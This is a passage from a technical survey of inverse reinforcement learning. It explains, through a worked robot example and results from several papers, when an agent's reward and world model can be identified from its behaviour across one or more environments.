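These equations are linear in the values. This assumption can be tested, unlike the anchor, because the equations may have no solution. In the kitchen, for example, both actions lead to the hall, so no reward of this kind can explain a preference for one of them. Cao and colleagues show that if solutions exist, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the equations determine the values up to a constant.

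They also give a simpler test for environments without randomness. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of links connects them. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. With a perfect door, the kitchen and the charger are linked, because the hall leads to both, but neither is linked to the hall. Adding 0.9 to the hall's reward and subtracting 1 from the other two would not change the robot's behavior. A third action, waiting in the hall, would link all three states and remove this ambiguity.

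With random transitions, the test also requires each state to have at least as many different actions as possible next states. The hall with a sticking door fails the test because it has three possible next states and only two actions. Here too, the option to wait is enough to make the reward unique up to a constant.

State-only rewards have helped in practice. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues (2018) disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged ant. An imitation method that did not separate the reward from the dynamics failed completely, while a method that tried to separate them recovered a reward from which the ant could learn a new, crawling gait. But the second method's guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that does not depend on actions. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet these conditions, because people usually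 care about the cost of their actions.

The third restriction applies to agents with a fixed number of steps and a reward that stays the same over time. Such an agent's policy depends on how many steps are left, so an observer sees more than one policy. On the last step, only the immediate reward and any final reward affect the agent's choice. The observer must know the final reward, and can then infer differences in immediate reward from the choice probabilities. Any differences in behaviour on earlier steps must come from the influence of future rewards.

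Kim and colleagues (2021) found that whether this is enough in a deterministic environment depends on the graph of possible moves. Cao and colleagues restate and extend their result. If the agent can reach every state from its starting point, and the lengths of its possible round trips have no common factor greater than 1, a long enough horizon makes the reward unique up to a constant. In an example by Cao and colleagues, the agent has one round trip of two steps and another of three, and a horizon of seven steps is enough.

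The robot with a perfect door fails the test because all its round trips have an even length. If it starts in the hall, it is there on every even step and elsewhere on every odd one. Adding 0.9 to all rewards in the hall and subtracting 1 from all the others therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount. If the door sticks half the time, a failed attempt is a round trip of one step. The more general condition of Cao and colleagues then holds, and three steps are enough to determine all six rewards up to a constant.

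Economists also often assume that the reward is a known function of a few unknown parameters. This can give a unique answer if no two parameter values give rewards that differ only by shaping. Like the anchor, this assumption is about the goal, and a good fit does not prove it correct.

### Comparing hard-optimal and soft-optimal behaviour

Skalse and Abate compare what can be inferred about the reward under the standard models of behaviour. They let the reward depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. In a fixed environment, only the average reward over an action's possible next states affects behaviour, so shifting reward between those states without changing the average leaves behaviour the same. They call this shift S'-redistribution.

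Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. This holds for both Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy policies with a known temperature λ. The two types of policy differ for the same reward, so the observer has to know which type the agent follows. If the temperature is unknown, so is the scale of the reward, because doubling both λ and every reward leaves the policy unchanged.

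How much a hard-optimal agent's policy reveals about its goal depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that mixes over all its best actions shows the observer which actions are optimal, while one that settles on a single best action reveals less. If a robot that mixes in this way always chooses a, the observer can rule out the zero reward, because under that reward the robot would also choose b.

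| Observed behaviour | Rewards that fit | What they agree on in the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-optimal, one best action per state | All that satisfy Ng and Russell's inequalities, including zero | The observed policy is optimal, perhaps along with many others |
| Hard-optimal, all best actions | All with exactly these best actions | Which policies are optimal |
| Soft-optimal, with known λ | One average reward r(s,a) for each value function | How all policies rank by value |

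The compatible rewards in the last row all rank policies the same way if the environment and discount factor stay the same, because shaping changes every policy's value by the same amount. An observer could therefore work out the best policy for an agent that is no longer allowed to use its favourite action. Hard-optimal data generally don't allow this, because they show which action is best but not how the others rank. Skalse and Abate show that the ranking is generally lost in all but the simplest environment, with one state and two actions.

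### Choosing one reward from many

Most algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning return a single reward even when many fit, so they need a rule for choosing. Ng and Russell choose the reward that makes the observed policy beat the alternatives by the largest margin. This rule also needs a bound on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the margin could grow without limit.

If the robot always chooses a and state rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the largest margin comes from setting R(K) = R(H) = 1 and R(C) = −1. This answer is unique, but it gives the hall the same reward as the kitchen, which nothing in the robot's behaviour supports. Rawat and Rust also cite an objection by Ziebart and colleagues that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, so it is wrong to treat them as clearly better than every alternative.

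Bayesian methods start with a prior probability for each reward and update it on the observed behaviour. Two rewards that predict the same behaviour have the same likelihood, so their relative probability never changes. If the prior makes the robot's original reward three times as likely as its shaped version, the posterior will too, after any number of visits to the hall. An advantage is that the posterior can represent the remaining ambiguity, as long as the user does not reduce it to a single most probable reward. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) showed that Ng and Russell's margin rule amounts to choosing the most probable reward under a prior that favours rewards with many zeros.

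Maximum-entropy methods describe the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as time spent in the kitchen. They select the most random policy among those that match the expert's expected discounted feature totals. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers for these matching constraints. The selected policy is unique, but several sets of weights can produce it. If some combination of features has the form of a shaping term, changing the weights along that combination does not affect the policy. With only a few features, there may be no such combination and the weights can be unique, but only because the chosen features exclude other rewards that would produce the same policy.

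With a separate feature for every state and action, all of the ambiguity returns, and the inferred reward depends on the algorithm. Rawat and Rust show that maximum-entropy methods are equivalent to maximizing the likelihood of the expert's choices. The likelihood doesn't change along shaping directions, so gradient ascent never moves along them. If it starts from zero and has the exact policy and transition function, it converges to the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares. The starting point, rather than the expert's behavior, determines which of the compatible rewards it finds.

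Imitating an expert does not require the right reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by the expert's unknown reward, though it may never recover that reward. If rewards are weighted sums of known features, any policy that accumulates the same total of each feature as the expert earns the same total reward, whatever the weights are.

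Shehab and colleagues study a harder problem, in which the reward can change at every step. The observer can then freely choose a value function for each time step. They look for the compatible reward that changes the fewest times. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping the reward constant for as long as the policy allows before starting a new interval. They prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time. They also look for rewards built from as few features as possible, but this optimization problem is harder, so they approximate it. Both rules can help when goals are stable or simple, but a stable goal might also explain the behavior of an agent whose goal changes often.

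Another option is to estimate the whole set of compatible rewards and postpone selecting one. A user can then check whether their decision depends on which reward is true. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) describes recent work that estimates this set.

### How fast the estimates converge

In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) study how much data these methods need when the observer has to estimate the policy. They first define a single target, the reward with the smallest average square among all those compatible with a soft-optimal policy. The average is weighted by how often the expert visits each state and takes each action. Exactly one reward meets this condition. For the soft-optimal robot with x = 2 and y = 1, it assigns 0.085 to a and −0.085 to b in the hall, 0.076 to any action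 in the kitchen and −0.077 to any action at the charger. The true average rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. They state that their rule selects a representative and does not remove the underlying ambiguity.

They then bound the error in estimating this representative. If the true policy belongs to a known class with a fixed number of parameters, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of observed steps. With continuous states, it falls roughly as N to the power −2β/(2β + d), where d is the number of state variables and β measures how smooth the Q-values are. For β = 2, halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data with two state variables and 11 times as much with ten. A matching lower bound shows that no method can achieve a better rate, even if the shaping function is known. The error in each state is weighted by how often the expert visits it,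 so the estimate may still be poor in states that the expert rarely enters.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, for agents that act for a fixed number of steps. They show that the squared error in the weights falls as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. They also prove this rate for the excess divergence between the expert's behaviour and the imitator's. Earlier results on performance guaranteed only 1/√n. The result does not require the expert to visit every state, and it holds even if no reward in the class explains the expert exactly.

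Their measure of error also leaves the ambiguity in place. It scales the error in each direction by the curvature of the loss function, which is how sharply the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. The fit doesn't worsen at all along a shaping direction, so any error there counts as zero.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also clarify how two common methods are related. One maximizes the likelihood of the expert's actions, and the other finds the reward under which the expert falls least short of soft-optimal performance. The two are equivalent with unlimited data, and in deterministic environments they are equivalent for any sample. When transitions are random and the sample is finite, chance variation in the observed outcomes affects them differently. The performance-based problem stays convex, so any local optimum is global, but the likelihood problem may have local optima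 that are not global.

### When the environment changes

The choice among compatible rewards begins to matter when someone uses the inferred reward in a different environment. In the original building, the robot's reward of 1.5 for a and 1 for b is observationally equivalent to the shaped reward, which gives 10 for b and subtracts 10 for leaving the charger. Suppose someone alters the building so that b leads straight back to the hall.

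Under the original reward, a is still slightly better, with a Q-value of 10.34 compared with 10.31 for taking b once and then always choosing a. Under the shaped reward, b still gives 10, but the robot never reaches the charger, so it never incurs the penalty for leaving it. Always choosing b now has a value of 100, so a robot that follows the shaped reward will choose b every time. Its return under the original reward is then 10 instead of 10.34.

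The loss is small here only because the two actions are nearly equal. If action a gave a reward of 15 and the charger's potential were 100, the original and shaped rewards would still agree in the first building. But in the altered building, a robot that follows the shaped reward would choose b and collect 10 instead of 103.

The reward for b contains a bonus that was correct only because b used to lead to the charger. If the observer had recorded the bonus as a reward for moving from the hall to the charger, it would have disappeared when b stopped leading there. But the observer never saw b lead from the hall back to the hall, so it cannot infer the reward for that move from the old behaviour.

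Even for moves the observer has seen, it may be unclear how the reward is divided among the outcomes. Suppose b gives a reward of 1.8 and the door still sticks half the time. Whether a gives 3 on success or 1.5 on every attempt, "always a" is worth 10.34 and "always b" is worth 9.47, so the robot chooses a. Once the door is repaired, "always a" is worth 15.79 if the reward is 3 on success, but only 7.89 if it is 1.5 per attempt, in which case the robot should switch to b.

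Changing the discount factor has a similar effect, even in the same building. The shaped reward gives a bonus now and a penalty one step later, and the two balance exactly only at γ = 0.9. With the original rewards of 1.5 and 1 and γ = 0.8, always choosing a is worth 5.36 and always choosing b is worth 2.78. Under the shaped reward, b is worth 5.56, so the robot would choose b.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the transition function differs in even one state, some of the rewards that fit the old behaviour disagree about the best policy in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. They also measure the disagreement on a scale from 0, where two rewards rank all policies the same way, to 1, the largest possible distance. However small the change in the environment, some pairs of compatible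 rewards are at distance 1 in the new one. This is a worst case over every reward that fits. A correct anchor, another justified restriction or watching the agent in a second environment can rule out the extreme ones. After the change to b, a robot with the original reward would still choose a, and an observer who saw this could reject the shaped reward.

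## Identifying a goal by observing the agent in several environments

Behaviour in a second environment can rule out rewards that fit perfectly in the first, as it ruled out the robot's shaped reward once b led back to the hall. If the agent keeps its goal, the right reward must explain the agent's behaviour under every transition function, and most rewards produced by potential shaping do not.

For a hard-optimal robot, each environment gives one inequality, and a well-chosen series of them can pin down the goal. Suppose the robot again receives x for arriving at the kitchen and y for arriving at the charger, with x/y = 3. An observer who does not know this ratio can adjust how often the door works and watch what the robot does in the hall:

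| How often the door works | Robot's choice | What the observer learns about x/y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | a | At least 1.53 |
| 25% | a | At least 2.58 |
| 12.5% | b | At most 4.68 |
| 18.75% | b | At most 3.28 |
| 21.875% | a | At least 2.88 |

Each additional door can narrow the interval further. The robot switches at p = 0.208, which happens only if x/y = 3. If x were smaller than y, the robot would choose b even with a perfect door, and the observer would have to make the route to the charger unreliable instead. To recover a world model, the observer keeps the environment fixed and varies the goal.

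### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how much an experimenter could learn about an agent's reward by choosing the transition function freely. Their agent is hard-optimal and receives a reward for arriving at each state. They call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment. They prove that two rewards are equivalent exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, which they call representational. They call any further ambiguity experimental, because more experiments can remove it.

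The one exception is a constant reward, which no series of experiments can rule out. Amin and Singh therefore only require their method to work for agents that prefer some policies to others.

To find the best and worst states, the experimenter first groups the states into pairs and builds an environment in which one action keeps the agent in place and the other moves it to the paired state. The agent's choice shows which state of each pair it prefers, so one environment halves the number of candidates. In the next environments, the agent chooses in each remaining state between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best state with probability 1 − α. The experimenter adjusts α until the agent is indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

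The experimenter can run these searches for all states at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and a permitted error of ε. With 100 states and an error of 1%, about 20 environments are enough. But few real experimenters can make an action move the agent from any state to any other.

Amin and Singh therefore also consider an experimenter with a fixed list of environments and a limited budget. Their greedy method picks the environment that is sure to eliminate the largest volume of candidate rewards, whatever the agent does. With a budget of 4.6n environments, the volume it is guaranteed to eliminate falls short of what the best possible strategy can guarantee with n environments by at most 1% of the initial volume. This guarantee assumes that the experimenter can compute the best choice exactly, but in their own tests Amin and Singh approximated it by sampling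 environments and rewards.

The tests used mazes of 100 cells, where one cell had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. The experimenter could choose where to put walls. With a single maze, even the best of many settings left an error above 5 in some cell. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had reduced the largest error to 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. The greedy method needed 16 mazes to reach 0.97. An error of 0.97 is almost as large as the smaller rewards, so the random mazes did not reliably show which cells had them.

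### Two soft-optimal policies

Soft-optimal choice probabilities contain more information than a single best action, so two environments may be enough. In one environment, the policy determines the reward once the observer picks a value function, and every value function is allowed. With two environments, the resulting rewards have to agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')]

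The subscripts refer to the two environments, which may differ in their transition functions, discount factors or both. For n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknown values. Cao and colleagues prove that if the equations determine the values up to a constant, then either exactly one reward, up to a constant, explains both policies, or none does. In linear-quadratic control, the type of problem that Kalman asked about, two different discount factors always suffice.

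*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this condition into a test that a computer can run. The test puts the coefficients of the equations in a matrix and computes its rank, the number of independent equations. The reward is unique up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. The rank can never be 2n, because adding a constant to every reward leaves both policies unchanged.

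Suppose the robot's rewards are attached to its actions, and an observer sees its policy before and after a repair that raises p from 0.5 to 1. With γ = 0.9, the matrix has these rows:

| State and action | V₁(H) | V₁(K) | V₁(C) | V₂(H) | V₂(K) | V₂(C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, a | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Hall, b | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Kitchen, a | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |
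| Kitchen, b | −0.9 | 1 | 0 | −0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Charger, a | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Charger, b | −0.9 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | 0 | 1 |

(The sign of the second environment's columns does not affect the rank.) With three states, the rank must be 5. Two rows are copies of others, so the rank is only 4 and the condition fails. The observer can now reject any shaping term that gives the kitchen and the hall different potentials, but the charger's potential can still take any value. The reward with a bonus of 9 for b and a penalty of 10 for leaving the charger therefore fits both policies, because repairing the door doesn't affect that route.

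If the builders who repair the door also open a passage, so that action b leads from the kitchen to the charger, the fourth row becomes (−0.9, 1, 0, 0, 1, −0.9). The rank then rises to 5, and the reward is unique up to a constant.

Adding a third environment can also make the goal identifiable. Rolland and colleagues extend the test to three policies, for which the rank must be 3n − 1. For example, the three environments could be the original building, the building with the repaired door, and one in which the door still sticks but b leads back to the hall. No two of these are enough, since both actions still have the same effect in the kitchen and at the charger. All three identify the goal because repairing the door reveals any difference in potential between the kitchen and the hall, and redirecting b reveals any difference between the charger and the hall.

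Two environments often suffice when the agent has more options. Rolland and colleagues generated random transition functions with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank condition held in all 100 trials. It also held on a 100-cell grid where the two environments differed in how often the agent moved in an unintended direction, and Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant.

If only the discount factor varies, the test is simpler. It uses a matrix whose rows are the differences, in each state, between the next-state probabilities of one action and those of each other action. The condition holds if this matrix has rank n − 1. For the robot with p = 0.5, the only non-zero row is (0.5, 0.5, −1), which comes from the hall. The rank is 1 instead of 2, so the condition fails. Letting the robot wait in the hall adds the row (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which raises the rank to 2, and the condition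 then holds.

Without that option, some very different rewards give the same behaviour under both discount factors. One example adds 0.18 to the reward for a in the hall, 2.21 to any action in the kitchen and 1.71 to any action at the charger. From the hall, these bonuses are worth 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 3.8 at γ = 0.8 whichever action the robot takes, so it has no reason to change its behaviour. But at γ = 0.5, they are worth 1.17 if it always chooses a and 1.14 if it always chooses b. Behaviour under two discount factors therefore does not always determine behaviour under a third. Rolland and colleagues prove that it does if there is an action that the agent can take before or after any other action without changing where it is likely to end up.

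### Preferences about things the agent cannot influence

Some parts of a reward cannot be identified, no matter how many environments we observe the agent in. Rolland and colleagues call a state variable exogenous if its next value depends only on its current value, not on the agent's actions or the other variables. The weather is an example. If the state includes such a variable, the reward is not identifiable even up to a constant.

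Suppose the lights in the robot's building run on a timer, and the robot receives a bonus whenever they are on. The bonus has the same expected value under every policy, so it never affects the robot's choices. Changing the timer would not reveal the bonus to an observer, because the robot still could not influence the lights. The observer could detect a preference for visiting the kitchen when the lights are on, but not a preference for the lights being on.

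For the robot with a perfect door, whether it is in the hall is a less obvious exogenous variable. The robot is there on every second step whatever it does, so we cannot infer a bonus for being there from its behavior under any discount factor. If the door sometimes sticks, the robot can influence how often it is in the hall, and the variable is no longer exogenous.

Rolland and colleagues also test a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identifying the reward would require a rank of 799, but two environments give only 552. If the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, the weights are unique, because this assumption excludes rewards that depend on productivity alone.

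### Transfer with a partly identified reward

A reward can give the right policy in a new environment even if it isn't the only one that fits the observed policies. Rolland and colleagues show that all the rewards that fit will do this exactly when observing the agent in the new environment would not rule any of them out. Their rank test can check this in advance.

Once the observer has seen the robot with a sticking door and then with a repaired one, only the charger's potential remains undetermined. This shaping term doesn't affect behaviour for any value of p, so the observer can predict exactly what the robot will do when the door works a quarter of the time. The prediction can fail if b leads somewhere new. Similarly, the observer can safely ignore a preference for having the lights on until the robot has a light switch.

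Rolland and colleagues studied an agent in a grid world with random wind. They found that observing it under four wind distributions was enough to predict its policy under a new one, although this did not determine a unique reward. More wind distributions added nothing. They suspect that four were enough because the wind could blow in four directions.

These results assume that the observer knows the agent's policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rank condition can be almost useless when the observer has only a finite number of demonstrations. Their example has two states, and the agent receives a reward of 1 in the second. The agent's actions have no effect in one environment, and in the other their only effect is that one action, taken in the first state,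 raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

A second agent has the opposite goal and loses 1 in the second state. With λ = 1, γ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, the first agent takes the crucial action on 49.8% of its visits to the first state, and the second agent takes it on 50.2%. An observer would need about 50,000 visits for this difference to reach two standard errors. With less data, the observer could easily mistake the first agent's goal for its opposite. In a new environment where the agent can choose to leave the second state, a policy based on the mistaken goal would leave when it should stay.

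Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank condition with a measure of how different the environments are. For each transition function, the shaping terms form a flat subspace in the space of all rewards. Two such subspaces always share the direction that adds a constant. The second principal angle between them, θ₂, measures how close they come to sharing another direction. If both observed policies are within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, the loss from using that reward in any environment is at most a constant times

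ε̂ / sin²(θ₂/2).

For small angles, halving θ₂ makes this bound four times as large. With rewards up to 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound's constant includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. According to the paper, this is a worst-case bound and may be far from tight, so it is more useful for comparing environments than for deciding how much data to collect. In the paper's grid-world tests, with demonstrations under a north wind and an east wind, stronger winds made the angle larger. The inferred reward was then closer to the true one and worked better under a south wind.

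Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough. Skalse and Abate find that compatible rewards can rank policies in opposite ways after any change to the environment, however small. The two results are consistent because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit the size of the rewards and measure lost value, and a reversed ranking loses little value if the policies' values are close.

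### Choosing environments to save demonstrations

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, while changing a simulator or moving a few objects in a laboratory is easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose among a finite list of environments in this situation. It assumes that the expert is soft-optimal with a known temperature and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

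Their algorithm first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then computes, for each environment, how strongly the expert's policy would respond to changes in the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain, and takes the next demonstration from the environment with the strongest response. Amin and Singh's greedy method also picks the most informative environment, but it measures information by the volume of rewards eliminated, which only makes sense if each policy rules some rewards out completely.

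After the first phase, the largest loss in any listed environment is roughly inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent features of the reward the environments can reveal, not on how many environments are listed. An environment outside the list may have an additional loss from features that none of the listed environments reveal. More demonstrations cannot reduce this additional loss.

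In a test with 100 random mazes, active selection did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. This result came from a version of the algorithm that skipped the first phase, and the guarantee does not cover that version. The full algorithm caught up with it after about 60 demonstrations. The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. The expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward.

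The benefit of active selection depends on which environments are available. When all the environments revealed the same information, it had no advantage over cycling through them. When some were redundant and others unusual, active selection's worst loss across 1,000 new environments was 36% lower than cycling's, after 100 demonstrations with each method. When the environments all differed from each other to a similar degree, it was 9% lower. These tests used small environments, in which the researchers could compute the optimal policies directly.

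If an expert can demonstrate in only one environment, better estimation may still help. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who has demonstrations from a source environment but only records of which states followed which actions in the target environment. The usual approach estimates the reward and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. The paper's minimax method instead solves the Bellman equations of both environments together, looking for value functions that satisfy them even under the test that would reveal the largest violation.

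They prove that, to a first approximation, this removes the effect of solving the source equation imperfectly. Errors in the estimated source transitions still carry over. For both methods, the bound on the loss in the target environment falls slowly, in proportion to one over the fourth root of the amount of data.

Hao and colleagues compare the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions, using 2,500 expert episodes and 25,000 episodes from the target environment. Solving the equations together reduced the mean squared error in the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7. The resulting policy was only slightly better, with a loss of 0.168 instead of 0.171. Neither method resolves the ambiguity in the reward. Both rely on an anchor, here the reward for giving no treatment, and any error in it would carry over to the target environment.

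### Does the agent keep its goal and know where it is?

All these methods assume that the agent has the same reward in every environment. This is a strong assumption when the demonstrations come from different people, such as drivers in two cities. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one agent while its environment changes over time, which makes a constant reward more plausible but does not guarantee it.

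The data can sometimes show that the goal has changed, because no single reward explains both policies. This check is more reliable when there are more actions. If the rank condition holds, two policies in an environment with n states and k actions must satisfy nk − (2n − 1) equations to be consistent with one reward. With 18 states and 5 actions there are 55 equations, and a change of goal would probably violate some of them. With the robot's three states and two actions there is only one equation, and the policies for many pairs of different goals would satisfy it.

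An unchanged goal can also look like a changed one. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. require r(s,a) to be the same in both environments, but repairing the door raises the robot's average reward for a even though its goal hasn't changed. The observer can avoid this mistake by assigning the reward to arriving at the kitchen, but must know that the reward depends on arriving there.

The agent must also know the transition function in each environment. Suppose the hard-optimal robot with x/y = 3 is pessimistic and always believes the door works half as often as it does. As the experimenter adjusts the door, the robot switches when the true p is 0.417 and its believed p is 0.208. An experimenter who assumes the robot knows the true p will infer x/y = 1.74. This wrong goal explains the robot's choice at every setting of the door, so the error will show up only if the robot's beliefs improve or the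 experimenter varies something else.

A newly changed environment makes such errors more likely, because the agent has had little time to learn about it. Waiting until the agent's behaviour settles can help, though a robot that has given up on the door may never discover that it works again. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues, show that their guarantees still hold if the agent is not quite optimal for the assumed reward, with an additional error that grows with the agent's shortfall. The guarantees therefore cover small mistakes, but a large and consistent false belief can make the permitted error too large for them to be useful.

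## From goal and policy to world model

An observer who knows that x/y = 3 and sees the hard-optimal robot choose a learns only that p ≥ 0.208. But if the observer can change the rewards, and the robot knows the new ones, each ratio tests a different value of p. The robot switches between the two actions when

p = 1 / ((1 + γ)(x/y) − γ).

Suppose the door really works 30% of the time and γ is 0.9. At x/y = 2 the robot chooses b, so p is at most 0.345. At 2.5 it chooses a, so p is at least 0.260. At 2.2 it chooses b and at 2.25 it chooses a, which puts p between 0.296 and 0.305. Testing more ratios narrows the interval toward 0.3. The observer searched for the robot's goal in a similar way, but varied the door and kept the rewards fixed.

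This calculation relies on already knowing most of the building, including that b always leads to the charger. Richens and colleagues show how to recover every transition probability without knowing any in advance.

### What the theorem assumes

The agent is a goal-conditioned policy, which takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen, then the charger, then the kitchen again", or several alternative sequences. Each sub-goal requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

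The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must not change over time. It must also be communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent must see the current state and follow a deterministic policy. It must also be competent, which means that for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.2 must succeed at least 40% of the time. The theorem assumes nothing about the agent's training or internal design.

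Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate of each transition probability P = P(s'|s,a) whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an optimal agent (δ = 0), goals of depth n = 101 and P = 0.3, the bound is 0.065. An agent with δ = 0.99, which may succeed only 1% as often as the best policy, has the same bound if its competence extends to depth 10,001. For any fixed δ below 1, the error goes to zero as n grows. A finer analysis shows that when δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks like δ/√n + 1/n.

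### Recovering a probability from bets

The proof is a procedure that an observer could carry out. To find p, the observer places the robot at the charger, where both actions lead to the hall, and gives it the goal of either taking a now and then having the door open at most k times in 20 attempts, or taking b now and then having it open more than k times. The choice between a and b has no other effect here, so it shows which outcome the robot is betting on.

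After that, the robot can do nothing to improve its chances. It must keep returning to the hall and trying the door, and each attempt works with probability p. In other environments, the assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other guarantees that it can always return for another attempt. The number of successes therefore has a binomial distribution, whatever the rest of the environment is like. For p = 0.3, an optimal robot chooses as follows:

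| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 23.8% | 76.2% | b |
| 5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | b |
| 6 | 60.8% | 39.2% | a |
| 7 | 77.2% | 22.8% | a |

The robot's choice switches at k = 6, the median number of successes. Dividing 6 by the 20 attempts gives an estimate of 0.30. This is exactly right only by coincidence, because an optimal robot would switch at the same k for any p between 0.279 and 0.328. More attempts narrow this range. Twenty attempts need a goal of depth 41, with one sub-goal for the declaration and two for each attempt.

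The observer needs only the first action each time, so the robot never has to play out a bet. A search that halves the range of k at each step takes about five questions. Repeating the search for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

An imperfect agent may accept the worse bet if its chance is at least 1 − δ times that of the better one. This blurs the switch:

| δ | Where the switch can occur | Possible estimates of p | Bound on the error |
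|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 5 or 6 | 0.25 to 0.30 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 5 to 7 | 0.25 to 0.35 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 3 to 9 | 0.15 to 0.45 | 0.32 |

The bound is loose in this example. Even a robot with δ = 0.9 can't be off by more than 0.15, because a larger error would require it to accept a bet with at most about 5% of the rival bet's chance of winning. With δ = 0.9, the bet it accepts must have at least 10% of that chance.

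The procedure can miss rare transitions. With 20 attempts, an optimal robot bets on no successes whenever p is below 3.4%, and the observer's estimate is then zero. If the tested transition were a 2% chance of falling down the stairs, the robot could answer every question correctly and the recovered model would still give the fall a probability of zero. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with a limited horizon or some failures need only a sparse model, which covers the more common transitions.

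### Goals about the next step

Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes need no world model. Richens and colleagues call an agent myopic if each of its goals concerns only the state right after its first action. An optimal myopic agent picks the action most likely to lead to one of the target states. Richens and colleagues prove that, given this agent's policy, any single transition probability could still be anything from 0 to 1.

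The proof uses ties between actions. If all actions have the same effect, any choice the agent makes is optimal, whatever the probability of any particular transition. The robot is a simpler example of choices that don't determine the transition probabilities. If its goal is to be in the kitchen at the next step, it takes action a from the hall whether the door works 90% of the time or 1%, since action b never leads there.

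This is consistent with the example of a robot with γ = 0, which also looks only one step ahead but switches exactly when p = y/x. The observer in that example could set one reward against another of a different size, whereas a myopic goal is either met or not. That observer also knew that b always reaches the charger, while the observer here knows no transitions in advance.

A goal of depth 3 is enough to show whether p is above or below one half. The robot bets on an outcome, tries the door once, and wins if the bet was right. Both possible bets are about the same transition, so the robot compares p with 1 − p, and the observer doesn't need to know what any other action does.

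### Agents with uneven competence

Real agents are unlikely to meet the same failure rate on every goal up to some depth. Richens and colleagues tested the recovery algorithm on agents that don't, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned a transition model from 500 to 10,000 random steps and planned with it. The algorithm had access only to the agents' choices.

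Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. For each agent, Richens and colleagues found the greatest depth at which its average failure rate stayed within 0.04. The models' average error fell roughly as one over the square root of this depth. At a depth of 600, the average error was 0.155 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.031 for those with 10,000.

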